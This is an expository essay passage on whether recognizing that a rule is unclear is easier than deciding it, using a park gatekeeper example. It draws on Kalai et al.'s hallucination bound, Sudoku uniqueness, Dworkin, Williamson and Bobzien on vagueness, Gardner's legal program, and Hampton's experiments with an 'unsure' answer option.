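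Finding the proof took about five times as long as verifying it. Elapsed time is a crude measure, since thousands of agents can do a lot of work in an hour. It may also understate the gap, because somebody has to write a proof in Lean's formal language before Lean can check it, and writing it partly involves finding things too. Mathematics is also a favorable example, because Lean can apply fixed rules to each step. No such program exists for checking whether a reading of the park rule is reasonable.

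### Generating valid answers and judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) expresses the intuition as an inequality. It compares two error rates for a base model, which is a language model that has learned to imitate a large body of text but has not yet been trained further to be a chatbot. The first, err, is the model's error rate when it generates text. The second, err_iiv, is its error rate on a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid.

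Half the items on the test are valid texts, drawn in the same way as the training data, and half are errors chosen at random. Nobody asks the model for its opinion in words. Instead, Kalai and colleagues count a text as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of possible valid texts, then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

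The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the cutoff and the share of real text that does. If the model is well calibrated and errors vastly outnumber valid texts, the last two terms are small, and the model's error rate when it generates is at least about twice its error rate when it judges.

The proof starts by doubling err_iiv. Because the test is half valid texts and half errors, this gives the share of real text that the model rejects plus the share of possible errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as their share of all errors. Calibration means that the share of the model's output below the cutoff is within δ of the share of real text below it. Valid texts below the cutoff make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output,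 since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the cutoff must be errors, and adding these to the accepted errors gives the inequality.

For example, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives all 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each date's probability, 1/365, is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as errors. Only the valid date is misclassified, which makes err_iiv one half. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero, and the inequality gives an error rate of at least 363/364. The actual error rate is slightly higher, at 364/365.

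The result assumes that every text is either valid or an error and that the training data contain no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect real models, which learn from imperfect data, to make even more errors. They also argue that ordinary training on text keeps δ small. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, so it doesn't violate the inequality. Later training can worsen calibration, so the result doesn't apply directly to finished chatbots.

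The inequality implies that if a well-calibrated model rarely generates errors, its probabilities must be good at separating valid texts from errors. But a model whose probabilities separate them well may still generate errors often.

A gatekeeper has only two outcomes to choose from, unlike a model generating text. Kalai and colleagues prove a related result for multiple-choice questions with exactly one valid answer. It replaces the factor of 2 with 2(1 − 1/C), where C is the number of choices, and err_iiv with the lowest error rate that any judge of the same type could achieve. With two choices the factor is 1, so the result no longer guarantees that generating is harder than judging. This makes sense, because anyone who works out that "admit" is wrong also knows that "refuse" is right.

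The assumption that exactly one answer is valid fails in a hard case. If an outcome is valid whenever a competent interpreter could defend it, then both outcomes are valid for the ambulance. A judge of validity could discover this by checking each outcome in turn. But if the judge is right 90% of the time on each outcome, and its errors are independent, it will be right on both only 81% of the time.

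These questions are also harder than they look. To decide whether anyone could defend admitting the ambulance, a person has to work out whether the rule has a defensible reading that admits it, without being given one to check.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models guess when they are unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score. They suggest telling models to answer only if their confidence is above a threshold t, with 1 point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model has a better than 90% chance of being right.

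That should encourage a model to flag cases where it is undecided between readings, but not hard cases where it is confident of one.

### A second solution to a Sudoku

A standard Sudoku has a 9 × 9 grid with some digits already filled in as clues. The solver has to complete the grid so that every row, every column and every 3 × 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Checking a filled grid requires no insight, because it only involves inspecting 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes and making sure that the clues are still in place.

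The filled grid doesn't directly show whether the puzzle has a second solution, but it sometimes contains a pattern that reveals one. Suppose row 1 has a 3 in column 2 and an 8 in column 5, while row 2 has an 8 in column 2 and a 3 in column 5. Swapping the 3 and the 8 in both rows leaves every row, column and box with the same digits. If none of those four cells was a clue, the new grid is a second solution.

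Finding this pattern proves that the puzzle has more than one solution, but failing to find it proves very little, because a second solution might differ from the first in dozens of cells.

Finding a second solution can be as hard as finding a first. Suppose we add a box marked "I give up" to a difficult puzzle, and the solver may either solve the puzzle or tick the box and leave the grid blank. Ticking the box is then an obvious solution. But the only way to find another is to solve the original puzzle, and knowing about the box doesn't help with that.

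Sudoku has no such box, but the computer scientists Takayuki Yato and Takahiro Seta proved in 2003 that it has the same difficulty if grids can be any size. Even when one solution is known, deciding whether there is another is *NP-complete*, which means that the problem is in NP and that a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every other problem in NP. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no such method exists.

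Proving that there is no second solution seems harder still. Two filled grids prove that a puzzle has two solutions, but nobody knows how to write a short, easily checked proof for every single-solution puzzle, whatever its size, that it has only one.

A rule's reasonable readings correspond to a puzzle's solutions, and the case at the gate corresponds to one cell. Readings may differ in ways that don't affect the truck, just as two different solutions may have the same digit in the top left corner. The gatekeeper needs to know whether any reasonable reading gives a different answer about the truck, which corresponds to whether any solution has a different digit in that cell. One reasonable reading that keeps the truck out doesn't settle this, and neither does one correctly filled grid in the puzzle.

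Yato and Seta's result is about the hardest puzzles as grids get larger, so it doesn't show that recognition is hard in practice. A computer can solve an ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku in a fraction of a second and then keep searching until it has ruled out any other solution. But nothing determines which readings of the park rule are reasonable as exactly as the rules of Sudoku determine which grids are solutions.

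### When someone else proposes the readings

When other people supply the readings, recognizing that a rule is unclear is much more like checking an answer. Suppose the ambulance driver tells the gatekeeper that the ban exists to protect people in the park, so it can't apply to someone coming to save one of them. A local resident objects that the sign says "no vehicles" and lists no exceptions. The gatekeeper can see at once that the two readings give opposite outcomes, and only has to judge whether each is reasonable. If both are, they show that the case is hard.

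Leike describes a similar division of labor in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are not very good at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a language model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is real. In the 2022 essay, Leike reported that people found 50% more flaws with a model's help than they would have alone, although the model wasn't better than people at the task. This suggests that people could recognize many flaws they had failed to find.

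A courtroom supplies readings in much the same way, since each side's lawyer has a strong incentive to look for one that helps. At the park gate, often no one proposes a reading. If a truck driver turns around without objecting, a gatekeeper who relies on objections will treat the case as clear. A developer could try to fill this gap by having one model argue for each outcome in every case.

The gatekeeper would still have to tell a reasonable reading from a merely clever one, and people disagree about where that line falls. A gatekeeper who can't see the flaw in the argument that a delivery truck isn't a visitor will flag a clear case as unclear.

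The bigger problem is that no pair of readings can show that a case is clear. Similarly, a programmer can check a bug that a model reports but has nothing to check when the model reports none. The analogy with checking an answer supports letting a system confirm that a case is hard after someone has argued it both ways. It gives no reason to trust the system when it turns the truck away because it has found no good argument for letting the truck in.

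## The argument that the line between clear and unclear cases is itself unclear

Before turning the truck away as a clear case, the gatekeeper has to reject the suggestion that a truck supplying the café is not a visitor. That requires some view of what the ban is for and how people in the town understand it, which is already an interpretation of the rule. If the gatekeeper has to interpret the rule to find out whether it needs interpreting, recognizing that a rule is unclear and deciding what it requires start to look like the same task.

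### Easy cases as a kind of hard case

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a well-known version of this argument in *Law's Empire* (1986). He imagined Hercules, a judge of superhuman ability who decides each case by asking which principles best fit and justify the community's past legal decisions. A critic might object that this is far too much theory for an easy case, and that Hercules needs a way to tell which cases are easy. Dworkin answered that easy cases are only special cases of hard ones. Hercules uses the same method for both, but in an easy case the answers are so obvious that nobody notices it.

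Dworkin's example was whether a driver may legally exceed the speed limit. People find this question easy because they assume at once that nobody competent could read the law as allowing it. Someone with very different convictions about justice might find the question harder, and might think everyone else overconfident even after reaching the same answer. Dworkin added that some questions are easy in one period, hard in the next, and then easy again with the opposite answer.

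Dworkin also held that the law has an answer even in hard cases, but his point about easy ones doesn't depend on that. If he is right, the gatekeeper's sense that the truck is an obvious case comes from beliefs about the rule, and is only as reliable as those beliefs. Recognizing that a rule is unclear would then take the same kind of knowledge as deciding what it requires. It could still take much less thought, since Hercules might spend a second on one case and a month on another.

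Hart's defenders had good reason to resist this argument. As Schauer explains, Hart accepted that judges have to consider what the law ought to be in penumbral cases, but wanted to show that they need only ask what it is in core cases. That contrast disappears if core cases call for the same kind of judgment as penumbral ones.

Schauer had defended the distinction in *Easy Cases* (1985), which points to the many legal questions that never reach a court. Ronald Reagan was then in his second term, and people knew without asking a lawyer that he could not run for a third. Questions like this stay out of court because disputes tend to get there only when both sides think they might win. Such examples are good evidence that people recognize huge numbers of clear cases without effort. Dworkin agreed that these cases are easy but disagreed about why, so the examples don't refute him. They also don't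 show that people can tell clear cases from unclear ones when a case is closer to the line.

Marmor (1990), in *No Easy Cases?*, separates two attacks on the distinction between easy and hard cases. In the more familiar one, Dworkin denies that legal standards leave hard cases open. The other, which Marmor sets out to answer, is that the distinction is an illusion because every case requires interpretation, as Fuller argued against Hart.

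Marmor's answer draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. If people had to interpret "no vehicles in the park" before they could follow it, they would also have to interpret their interpretation, such as "no motor traffic", because it is just another form of words, and so on without end. Since people do follow rules, there must be a way to grasp a rule without interpreting it. In an easy case, according to Marmor, the gatekeeper simply understands the rule. Someone who doubts that a bus is a vehicle probably doesn't know the word, and has not found a rival interpretation of the rule.

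This stops the regress, but it doesn't give the gatekeeper a way to tell when understanding is enough. A gatekeeper who turns away an ambulance because "an ambulance is a vehicle" also seems to be acting on a plain understanding of the words, and may feel as sure as when turning away the bus.

Hart had suggested something closer to a test in *The Concept of Law* (1961), which describes plain cases as familiar ones that recur in similar contexts and that people generally agree on how to classify. But familiarity and agreement come in degrees. Crowe's *Not-So-Easy Cases* (2018) adds a middle category for this reason. A judge's intuition fully resolves an easy case, tentatively resolves a not-so-easy one, and leaves a hard one unresolved. Crowe thinks most appeals belong in the middle category. A gatekeeper could put doubtful cases there, but would then have two lines to find, since it isn't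 always obvious whether an intuition is tentative.

### Borderline cases of "borderline"

Suppose the town lines up 100 electric carts outside the park. Cart 1 is a toy that fits in a child's hand, cart 100 is as big as a delivery truck, and each cart is slightly bigger than the one before it. Cart 1 is clearly not a vehicle and cart 100 clearly is. No single step seems large enough to turn a non-vehicle into a vehicle, but if no step does, then cart 100 isn't a vehicle either. This is a version of the *sorites paradox*.

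The term "borderline case" seems to have borderline cases of its own. Philosophers call this *higher-order vagueness*. If the carts in the middle are borderline, there should be a first borderline cart, but no step seems large enough to turn a clear non-vehicle into a borderline case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with twilight, which lies between day and night. People are as unsure when twilight begins as when day ends.

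The word "reasonable" has the same problem. Suppose every clearly reasonable reading of the park rule keeps the truck out, but one reading that lets it in is on the border between reasonable and silly. Then whether the truck is a clear case is also borderline.

Philosophers disagree about how many levels of borderline cases there are. One argument that the levels never end is that a new word invented for only the cases beyond doubt would itself be vague. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, finds it very plausible that the new word would be vague, but questions whether this is enough to establish the whole hierarchy. The gatekeeper has a problem either way, because a single extra level is enough to make the edge of the clear cases hard to find.

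### Williamson's margin for error

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that one of the carts really is the first vehicle, though nobody can know which. His argument, which he developed in *Vagueness* (1994), runs roughly as follows:

1. If someone knows something, they could not easily have been wrong about it. A lucky guess is not knowledge.
2. The boundary of "vehicle" depends on how people use the word. If they had used it very slightly differently, the boundary would have been a few carts further along, and the gatekeeper would not have noticed.
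3. A gatekeeper who is right about a cart very close to the boundary could therefore easily have been wrong, and so doesn't know.
4. To know that a cart is not a vehicle, the gatekeeper needs a margin for error: the next few carts must not be vehicles either.

Suppose that the margin is five carts and that the first vehicle, unknown to anyone, is cart 41. The gatekeeper can know that cart 35 is not a vehicle, because cart 40 isn't one either. Cart 36 is not a vehicle, but the gatekeeper can't know this, because cart 41 is one. The first cart the gatekeeper can know to be a vehicle is cart 46. The ten carts from 36 to 45 are borderline.

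The same argument applies to the gatekeeper's knowledge of what they know. To know that cart 35 is one of the knowable carts, the gatekeeper would need cart 40 to be knowable too, and it isn't. Each further level of knowledge requires another margin of five carts on each side.

| What the gatekeeper can know | Non-vehicles | Vehicles | Carts left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the cart is a vehicle | 1–35 | 46–100 | 10 |
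| That they know this | 1–30 | 51–100 | 20 |
| That they know that they know | 1–25 | 56–100 | 30 |

By the eighth level, even the toy is among the carts left over. Bobzien (2015), in *Columnar Higher-Order Vagueness, or Vagueness Is Higher-Order Vagueness*, counts it as an advantage of her theory that the cases at the two ends are not borderline at any level.

If Williamson is right, some clear cases are easier to decide than to recognize as clear. A gatekeeper can know that cart 33 is not a vehicle without being able to know that it is a clear case. A cautious gatekeeper who decides only the cases they know to be clear will leave 20 carts undecided, including 10 for which they could have known the right answer.

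### Bobzien's hidden borderline cases

Bobzien thinks that if something is clear, it is also clear that it is clear. It sounds absurd to say that a patch is clearly blue but that this isn't clear. Bobzien's *If it's clear, then it's clear that it's clear, or is it?* examines this principle, starting from a remark by the historian of philosophy Jonathan Barnes.

In the 2015 theory, CA means that one can tell that A is true. "One" stands for people who have nothing wrong with them that would affect their judgment of A, so the failure to tell is never the judge's fault. A is borderline, written BA, if such people can tell neither that A is true nor that it is false:

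BA = ¬CA ∧ ¬C¬A.

Bobzien's principle about clear cases is

CA → CCA,

so anyone qualified who can tell that cart 100 is a vehicle can also tell that they can tell. The distinctive principle of the theory concerns borderline cases:

BA → BBA.

If qualified people can't tell whether a cart is a vehicle, they can't tell whether it is a borderline case either. Putting BA in place of A in the definition of "borderline" gives

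BBA = ¬CBA ∧ ¬C¬BA.

The term ¬CBA means that nobody can tell that the cart is borderline. So no borderline cart is clearly borderline. The theory also implies that nobody can tell whether the line contains any borderline carts.

This explains why the change along the line of carts seems smooth. If people could recognize the first borderline cart as borderline, they would notice a step between it and the last clear non-vehicle. Bobzien accepts that there is a last clear case, but the theory implies that no one can find it.

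Bobzien distinguishes two senses of "borderline" in reply to people who point to what look like clear borderline cases, such as a patch of color halfway between blue and green. Calling the patch borderline can mean that there's no way to decide whether it's blue or green, or that it's neither and falls somewhere in between. The second meaning does decide something, because it puts the patch in a third category. A patch can clearly belong to that category, but Bobzien's theory is about the first sense, in which the question can't be decided.

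Keefe (2015), in *Modelling higher-order vagueness*, objects that a person can sometimes tell that they can't tell. Bobzien's *Reply to R. Keefe's 'Modelling higher-order vagueness ...'* points out that the original paper had already answered this. The person may mean only that they themselves can't tell, while allowing that someone better qualified might. Otherwise, they must have noticed something that sets the case apart from the clear ones and started using "borderline" in the in-between sense.

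Bobzien's result is nearly the reverse of the earlier one about pairs of readings, in which a gatekeeper could prove that a case was hard but not that it was clear. For Bobzien, a qualified person can always tell that a clear case is clear but can never tell that a borderline case is borderline. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of hard case. The gatekeeper can show that the ambulance is a hard case by stating two readings and the reasons for each, but may have nothing comparable to point to for a cart that is slightly too big to be a toy.

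So a gatekeeper who flags a case only after establishing that it is hard will tend to miss cases of vagueness. It is safer to flag any case that the gatekeeper can't tell is clear, which doesn't require identifying borderline cases. But Bobzien's qualified people are idealized, and real gatekeepers will sometimes think they can tell that a case is clear when they can't. People's verdicts on borderline cases are often unstable, so a gatekeeper who feels sure today may have felt differently yesterday.

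### Flagging the doubtful cases too

Neither theory gives the gatekeeper a way to find the exact edge of the clear cases, but the gatekeeper may not need one. Suppose that carts 36 to 45 are borderline and that the gatekeeper can estimate a cart's place in the line to within five places. If the gatekeeper flags only the carts that seem to fall between 36 and 45, cart 36 will sometimes be mistaken for cart 31 and treated as clear. The gatekeeper can catch all ten borderline carts by flagging every cart that seems to fall between 31 and 50.

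The gatekeeper may mistakenly flag carts 26 to 35 and 46 to 55, which are clear. That is at most 20 false alarms, and the gatekeeper will always decide the other 70 clear carts. The edge of the wider group is no easier to find than the edge of the narrower one, but a mistake there only means that a person looks at a cart like number 33 unnecessarily. Higher-order vagueness therefore rules out a perfect detector, but not one that avoids misses by accepting some false alarms.

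Wrongly flagging a case as unclear can do harm if nobody follows it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people who wrongly decide that a question has no answer will stop looking for one. For example, an anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the rib cage, even though the question sounds as if it has no answer. A gatekeeper who escalates a case at least passes the question to someone who can keep looking.

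A wider margin helps only with cases that are doubtful because they are close to the edge. An ambulance may be as big as cart 95, far from any borderline cart, and a gatekeeper who looks only at size will not notice that the case is doubtful. The width of the margin is also a choice, and even judges disagree about how clear a text must be to count as clear.

### A program that had to draw the line

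Anne Gardner had to make such choices in the 1980s, when she wrote a program at Stanford that separated easy legal questions from hard ones. In her dissertation, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, she remarked that legal writers had more often taken the distinction for granted than explored it, and she offered some initial heuristics for making it.

The program analyzed law school exam questions about offer and acceptance, the part of contract law that covers whether two parties have reached an agreement. In a review of Gardner's book based on the dissertation, Evens (1989) notes that these questions require little legal background. They also depend more on past cases than on statutes, so rules guide the answers but don't fully determine them.

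Gardner represented the facts of each question as logical formulas. A network laid out the possible steps in a negotiation, such as an offer, a counteroffer or an acceptance, and the program went through the events one by one to determine which steps each could be. It drew on if-then rules that defined the main legal terms, other rules that covered common sense, and stored examples of clear, typical instances of various terms.

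Gordon (1990), in *An Abductive Theory of Legal Issues*, describes how the program classified a question as hard. Some of its rules formed competing sets that represented different interpretations of the same legal source, and a question was hard if it depended on a term that competing rules defined. When it had no more rules to apply, the program compared the facts with its examples and classified the question as easy if one matched exactly and hard otherwise. A question was also hard if an example contradicted a general rule, in which case the program recorded both answers.

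Suppose a hotel writes to a furniture maker, "Can you supply 50 chairs at $40 each?", and the maker replies, "We accept your offer." If the rules don't settle whether the hotel's letter is an offer, the program looks for a matching example. If it finds none, it splits the analysis into one branch where the letter is an offer and another where it is only an inquiry. The program outputs a tree of these branches and leaves out the easy questions, which it settles by deduction.

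Gardner justified this approach with legal philosophy. The stored examples represent Hart's core of settled meaning, and checking them helps prevent a rule from being applied too mechanically. Competing rules show where lawyers have already disagreed. Evens describes the program's task as separating the problems it can handle from those on which experts may disagree.

In one sense, the program could recognize a hard question without working out which answer was better. But Gardner had already decided which rules competed and which examples were clear, so much of the judgment that Dworkin described went into the program before it processed any exam questions. Because the program required an exact match, it would also flag questions as hard when the facts were unfamiliar but the answer was obvious, and it could miss a hard question if Gardner had not entered the relevant conflict. Evens praised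 the book's worked examples, but examples chosen to illustrate a program can't establish how often it makes either mistake.

Gordon suspected that the program found too many issues. It seemed to examine each step of an argument separately, so it might flag a question that made no difference to the outcome. If the hotel and the furniture maker have no contract for some other reason, nobody needs to know whether the letter was an offer. Gardner later wrote, in *Rules and Cases for Legal Reasoning*, that computer models had barely begun to reflect how complicated rules and cases are. Lawyers can argue even about a rule's logical structure, and may have to combine rules that legislators adopted for different purposes. Researchers still build on her distinction, and *Hardness of Case-Based Decisions* (2021) presents a formal theory of what makes a legal decision hard.

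Gordon's definition of a clear case counts only known interpretations of the law, so a new interpretation can make a clear case hard or reverse its answer. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court refused to let a murderer inherit from his victim, although the written rules of inheritance contained no such exception. Gordon calls a case "retrospectively hard" if it is clear both before and after a new interpretation, but with opposite results.

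Gordon thought the distinction was still useful. People who rely on the law to make plans always run some risk that a court will reinterpret it, but they can plan as long as that risk is smaller in some cases than in others. A gatekeeper can likewise turn away the truck while accepting a small chance that a court will disagree.

Gordon expected that, depending on the logic used, a computer might take impractically long to check whether a case was clear, or might never finish, even with a fixed list of interpretations. Gordon also left open how to find objective criteria for separating plausible interpretations from "ludicrous" ones. The theory assumes that every interpretation on the list is reasonable.

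## Experiments on whether people can tell which cases are borderline

Gardner told her program in advance which rules competed. A gatekeeper usually has no such list and relies on a feeling that the truck is a clear case and the bicycle isn't. Psychologists have tested how reliable such feelings are, mostly by asking people about everyday categories such as fruit, furniture and sports.

McCloskey and Glucksberg, in *Natural categories* (1978), gave 30 college students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first was an example of the second. The students judged every pair twice, in separate sessions. They agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. On items in between, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often changed their own answers from one session to the next. Koriat and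 Sorka (2017) describe extensive later evidence of both kinds of inconsistency.

So people disagree about bookends partly because many of them have no settled view. But the students could answer only yes or no, so the experiment couldn't show whether they knew which of their answers were unsettled.

### Adding an "unsure" option

Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, tested whether people can tell which cases are borderline by letting some of them answer "unsure" as well as yes or no. Suppose a student keeps changing their mind about whether an olive is a fruit, but knows that olives are a doubtful case. If the student has to choose between yes and no, they may say yes this week and no next week. With the "unsure" option, they can give the same answer both times. So if people know which cases are borderline, the extra option should make their answers more stable.

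The *threshold model*, which Hampton and colleagues take from *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007), predicts that the "unsure" option won't help. In this model, people judge how similar an item is to their idea of a typical fruit, and call it a fruit if the similarity is above some threshold. Both the similarity judgment and the threshold vary a little from one occasion to the next. Someone with an "unsure" option uses two thresholds, a high one for "definitely a fruit" and a low one for "definitely not a fruit", but the same random variation affects both.

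For example, suppose the gatekeeper judges the town's 100 electric carts by eye, and a cart can seem up to five places higher or lower in the line than it really is. If the gatekeeper counts every cart that seems to be number 41 or above as a vehicle, the answers for carts 36 to 45 may change from day to day. If the town then asks which carts are *definitely* vehicles, and the gatekeeper raises the cutoff to 61, the answers for carts 36 to 45 become stable. But the answers for carts 56 to 65 become unstable, so there are still ten carts whose answers may change.

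Hampton and colleagues compare this to jury decisions. In an English civil trial, jurors decide which side has the better case, while in a criminal trial they convict only if the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The criminal standard is higher, but jurors don't find it easier to agree on whether the evidence meets it.

### Comparing three answers with two

In the first experiment, 32 students judged 150 statements and then judged them again a week later. Fifty statements were about categories ("An olive is a fruit"), 50 about general knowledge ("Platinum is more expensive than diamond") and 50 about the students' own lives ("I have worn a grey hat"). Half the students chose between "true" and "false". The others could say that they were 100% sure a statement was true, 100% sure it was false, or not 100% sure either way. The instructions told them not to worry about using the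 middle option too much.

Repeating an answer is harder with three choices than with two, so comparing the raw figures would be unfair. Hampton and colleagues therefore merged the three answers into two, in two different ways. They first counted everything except "100% sure it's true" as a single answer. For the category statements, students gave the "sure it's true" answer both times in 36% of cases and stayed within the other two answers, even if they switched between them, in 44%, so they were consistent in 80%. Merging everything except "100% sure it's false" gave 82%. The average, 81%, is comparable with the 82% for students who had only two answers.

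The extra option had thus made no difference to the category statements. For general knowledge, it raised consistency from 82% to 90%.

The second, larger experiment looked only at categories. Sixty-two students judged 132 items twice, two weeks apart. Their judgments were consistent 83.2% of the time when they had two answers to choose from and 83.6% when they had three. The standard errors are 0.7 and 0.9 percentage points (it is unclear which belongs to which figure), so the third answer might have improved consistency by two or three points. An improvement as large as the one for general knowledge is very unlikely.

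In the third experiment, 44 students judged new general knowledge statements, along with statements about their aspirations and beliefs. The beliefs were mostly ethical or religious, such as "Animal testing is wrong". The figures for this experiment in the table below are approximate because they come from rounded percentages.

| Experiment | Subject | Consistency with two answers | Consistency with three answers |
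|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Categories | 82% | 81% |
| 1 | General knowledge | 82% | 90% |
| 1 | Own life | 88% | 86% |
| 2 | Categories | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| 3 | General knowledge | 81% | 92% |
| 3 | Ethical and religious beliefs | 91% | 88% |
| 3 | Aspirations | 91% | 88.5% |

The "unsure" option again helped only with general knowledge. For beliefs and aspirations, consistency was slightly lower with three answer options, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

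Merging the answers creates a problem of its own, because rare answers look more consistent than common ones. If someone says yes to an item with probability p on each occasion, independently, the probability of getting the same answer twice is

p² + (1 − p)².

If someone answers "true" with probability p on each of two independent occasions, the two answers will match 50% of the time when p is 0.5 and 82% of the time when p is 0.9. In the first experiment, students with three options were sure that a general knowledge statement was true only 24% of the time, while those with two options said "true" 45% of the time. Some of the gain in stability could therefore be an artifact of how common each answer was. When Hampton and colleagues adjusted for this, general knowledge still differed from beliefs and aspirations in the third experiment, and the extra option still made no difference to categories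 in the second.

A fourth experiment used a single group of forty students instead of comparing two groups. The students rated each statement as "100% sure it's true", "probably true", "probably false" or "100% sure it's false". Hampton and colleagues split this scale at each of its three possible points and estimated how well a student's answers in one session predicted their answers in the next. For general knowledge, the correlation was 0.77 when the split was between true and false, 0.83 when it separated "100% sure it's true" from the other answers, and 0.88 when it separated "100% sure it's false" from the others. For categories, and for likes and dislikes, the three correlations did not differ reliably.

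### Knowing that information is missing

General knowledge may be different because people can notice that they know nothing relevant. Hampton and colleagues draw on Glucksberg and McCloskey's earlier proposal that people first search their memory for relevant information. In 1981, someone who was asked "Does Margaret Thatcher use an electric toothbrush?" would find nothing and quickly answer "don't know". They would find nothing a week later either, so that answer is stable.

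Someone deciding whether an olive is a fruit always finds relevant facts to weigh. Olives grow on trees and have stones, but people rarely eat them for dessert. The person may weigh these facts and reach a different conclusion next time. In the first experiment, students who were unsure about a general knowledge statement were unsure again a week later 81% of the time, compared with 54% for a category statement.

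If this explanation is right, people should give stable "unsure" answers when asked to categorize something they don't recognize. Hampton and colleagues suggest testing this by asking whether a euglena, a single-celled organism, is an animal. They also mention two unpublished studies in which an "unsure" option did make answers more consistent, one on the meanings of unfamiliar words and one on memory for a short video.

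This is roughly the difference between underspecification and vagueness. A gatekeeper who has never seen the town's list of permitted delivery companies can reliably report that. But a gatekeeper who knows plenty about bicycles and parks may still find the bicycle case clear one day and doubtful another. People who check loan applications might likewise use a "missing information" verdict more consistently than a "needs human judgment" one, though these experiments didn't test that.

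### How much the experiments show about recognition

Hampton and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that people can spot borderline cases more reliably than they can decide them. If it were easier to tell whether a case is clear than to decide yes or no, people should have been more consistent in saying "definitely a fruit" than in saying "a fruit". They were neither more nor less consistent, so the result doesn't show that recognition is harder either.

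However, a person who flags unclear cases has to draw two boundaries consistently, one between "unsure" and a definite yes and the other between "unsure" and a definite no. In the second experiment, students who had the "maybe" option used it in at least one session for about 31% of the items they judged, but in both sessions for only 10%. If these students had been gatekeepers who escalated every "maybe", only about a third of the cases they escalated in either session would have been escalated in both. In 6% of cases, a student's answer changed from "definitely yes" to "definitely no" two weeks later, or the reverse.

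The students also used "maybe" sparingly, for only 19% of answers in the first session. Hampton and colleagues had chosen the items so that about half would split people, with between 25% and 75% saying yes. Even if every "maybe" had been about one of these contested items, students would have flagged fewer than two in five of them, and a gatekeeper with the same habits would miss most of the hard cases.

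An unsteady line can still be useful. In the cart example, moving the line from 41 to 61 doesn't reduce the number of unstable answers, but it does stop the gatekeeper from calling cart 45 a vehicle. Students who say "definitely" only when they feel sure may likewise make fewer mistakes about the items near the middle. The experiments can't show how many fewer, because they measured consistency, not accuracy. Someone who says every week that a tomato is definitely not a fruit is consistent but overlooks the botanical meaning of the word.

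There are other reasons for caution in applying the results to rules. The participants were all students in London, and most were women. They judged single words with no rule or purpose to guide them, and a much larger share of the items were borderline than would be the case for traffic at a park gate. They also didn't have to give reasons. A gatekeeper who has written down two arguments about the ambulance might flag it every time, because the arguments don't change from week to week.

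The experiments also asked people only how sure they themselves were. Someone who is completely sure of one outcome may still know that other competent people would defend the opposite outcome.

### One reader's doubt, or disagreement among readers

Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, warn that people often disagree about untypical cases without feeling any doubt. Their example comes from the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who asked 67 people whether a character called "Superfan" had lied. Superfan phones his boss on the day of a big game to say he is sick. He thinks he is making an excuse, but his slight stomach ache turns out to be food poisoning. The average answer was 4.61 on a scale from 1 (definitely not a lie) to 7 (definitely a lie). Although that is close to the midpoint, only 12% couldn't decide, while 57% thought he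 had lied and 31% thought he hadn't.

In their 2010 paper *Ambiguity About Ambiguity*, the law professors Ward Farnsworth and Anup Malani, with Dustin Guzior, asked whether a lawyer who calls a text ambiguous means that a reader is uncertain what it means or that readers would disagree about it, even if each of them is certain. The distinction comes from the paper's abstract, which appears in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010).

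In "Ambiguity about Ambiguity" (2010), Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani asked nearly 1,000 law students about unclear statutes. Students' policy preferences strongly influenced their answers when they were asked whether a statute was ambiguous in their own view. The preferences didn't have that effect when students were asked whether other readers would agree about what the statute meant.

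This makes it risky to rely on a feeling of clarity. One gatekeeper may find the rule clear partly because they badly want to let the ambulance in, and another partly because they resent every vehicle in the park. If both are also sure they are right, neither will escalate the case. Asking "Would other people read this rule differently?" should help them notice that the rule is unclear.

In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani found a similar effect of wording when they asked what a law meant instead of whether it was ambiguous. They gave more than 1,500 law students the facts of several US Supreme Court cases. In one, a federal law added prison time for anyone who "uses" a firearm in relation to a drug trafficking offense, and the defendant had tried to trade a gun for cocaine. The students said which outcome they preferred as policy, then interpreted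 the law while trying to set that preference aside.

Students tended to interpret the law in line with their preferences, whether they were looking for its ordinary meaning or for what its drafters probably wanted. The link was weaker when they were asked how ordinary readers would understand it. Students also tended to predict that courts would do what they themselves preferred, and Farnsworth and colleagues found no comparable way to reduce that tendency.

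A link between preference and interpretation doesn't prove that preferences distort interpretation, because a student who thinks the law covers the trade may come to believe that it should. But if that were the whole explanation, it would be odd for the link to weaken when students are asked about ordinary readers, since most students presumably consider their own reading ordinary.

Asking about other readers may make an answer less biased, but it doesn't make people good at predicting what other readers think.

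### Guessing how many others agree

Solan and colleagues tested this on 120 people waiting at a concession stand in a park. Each read a story about an insurance claim that depended on the meaning of one term. In one story, workers had breathed in contaminated sand while testing sandblasting equipment, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused their illness. In the other, the shock from builders' dynamite had damaged a house, and the question was whether "earth movement" had caused the damage. Real courts had reached conflicting decisions about similar claims.

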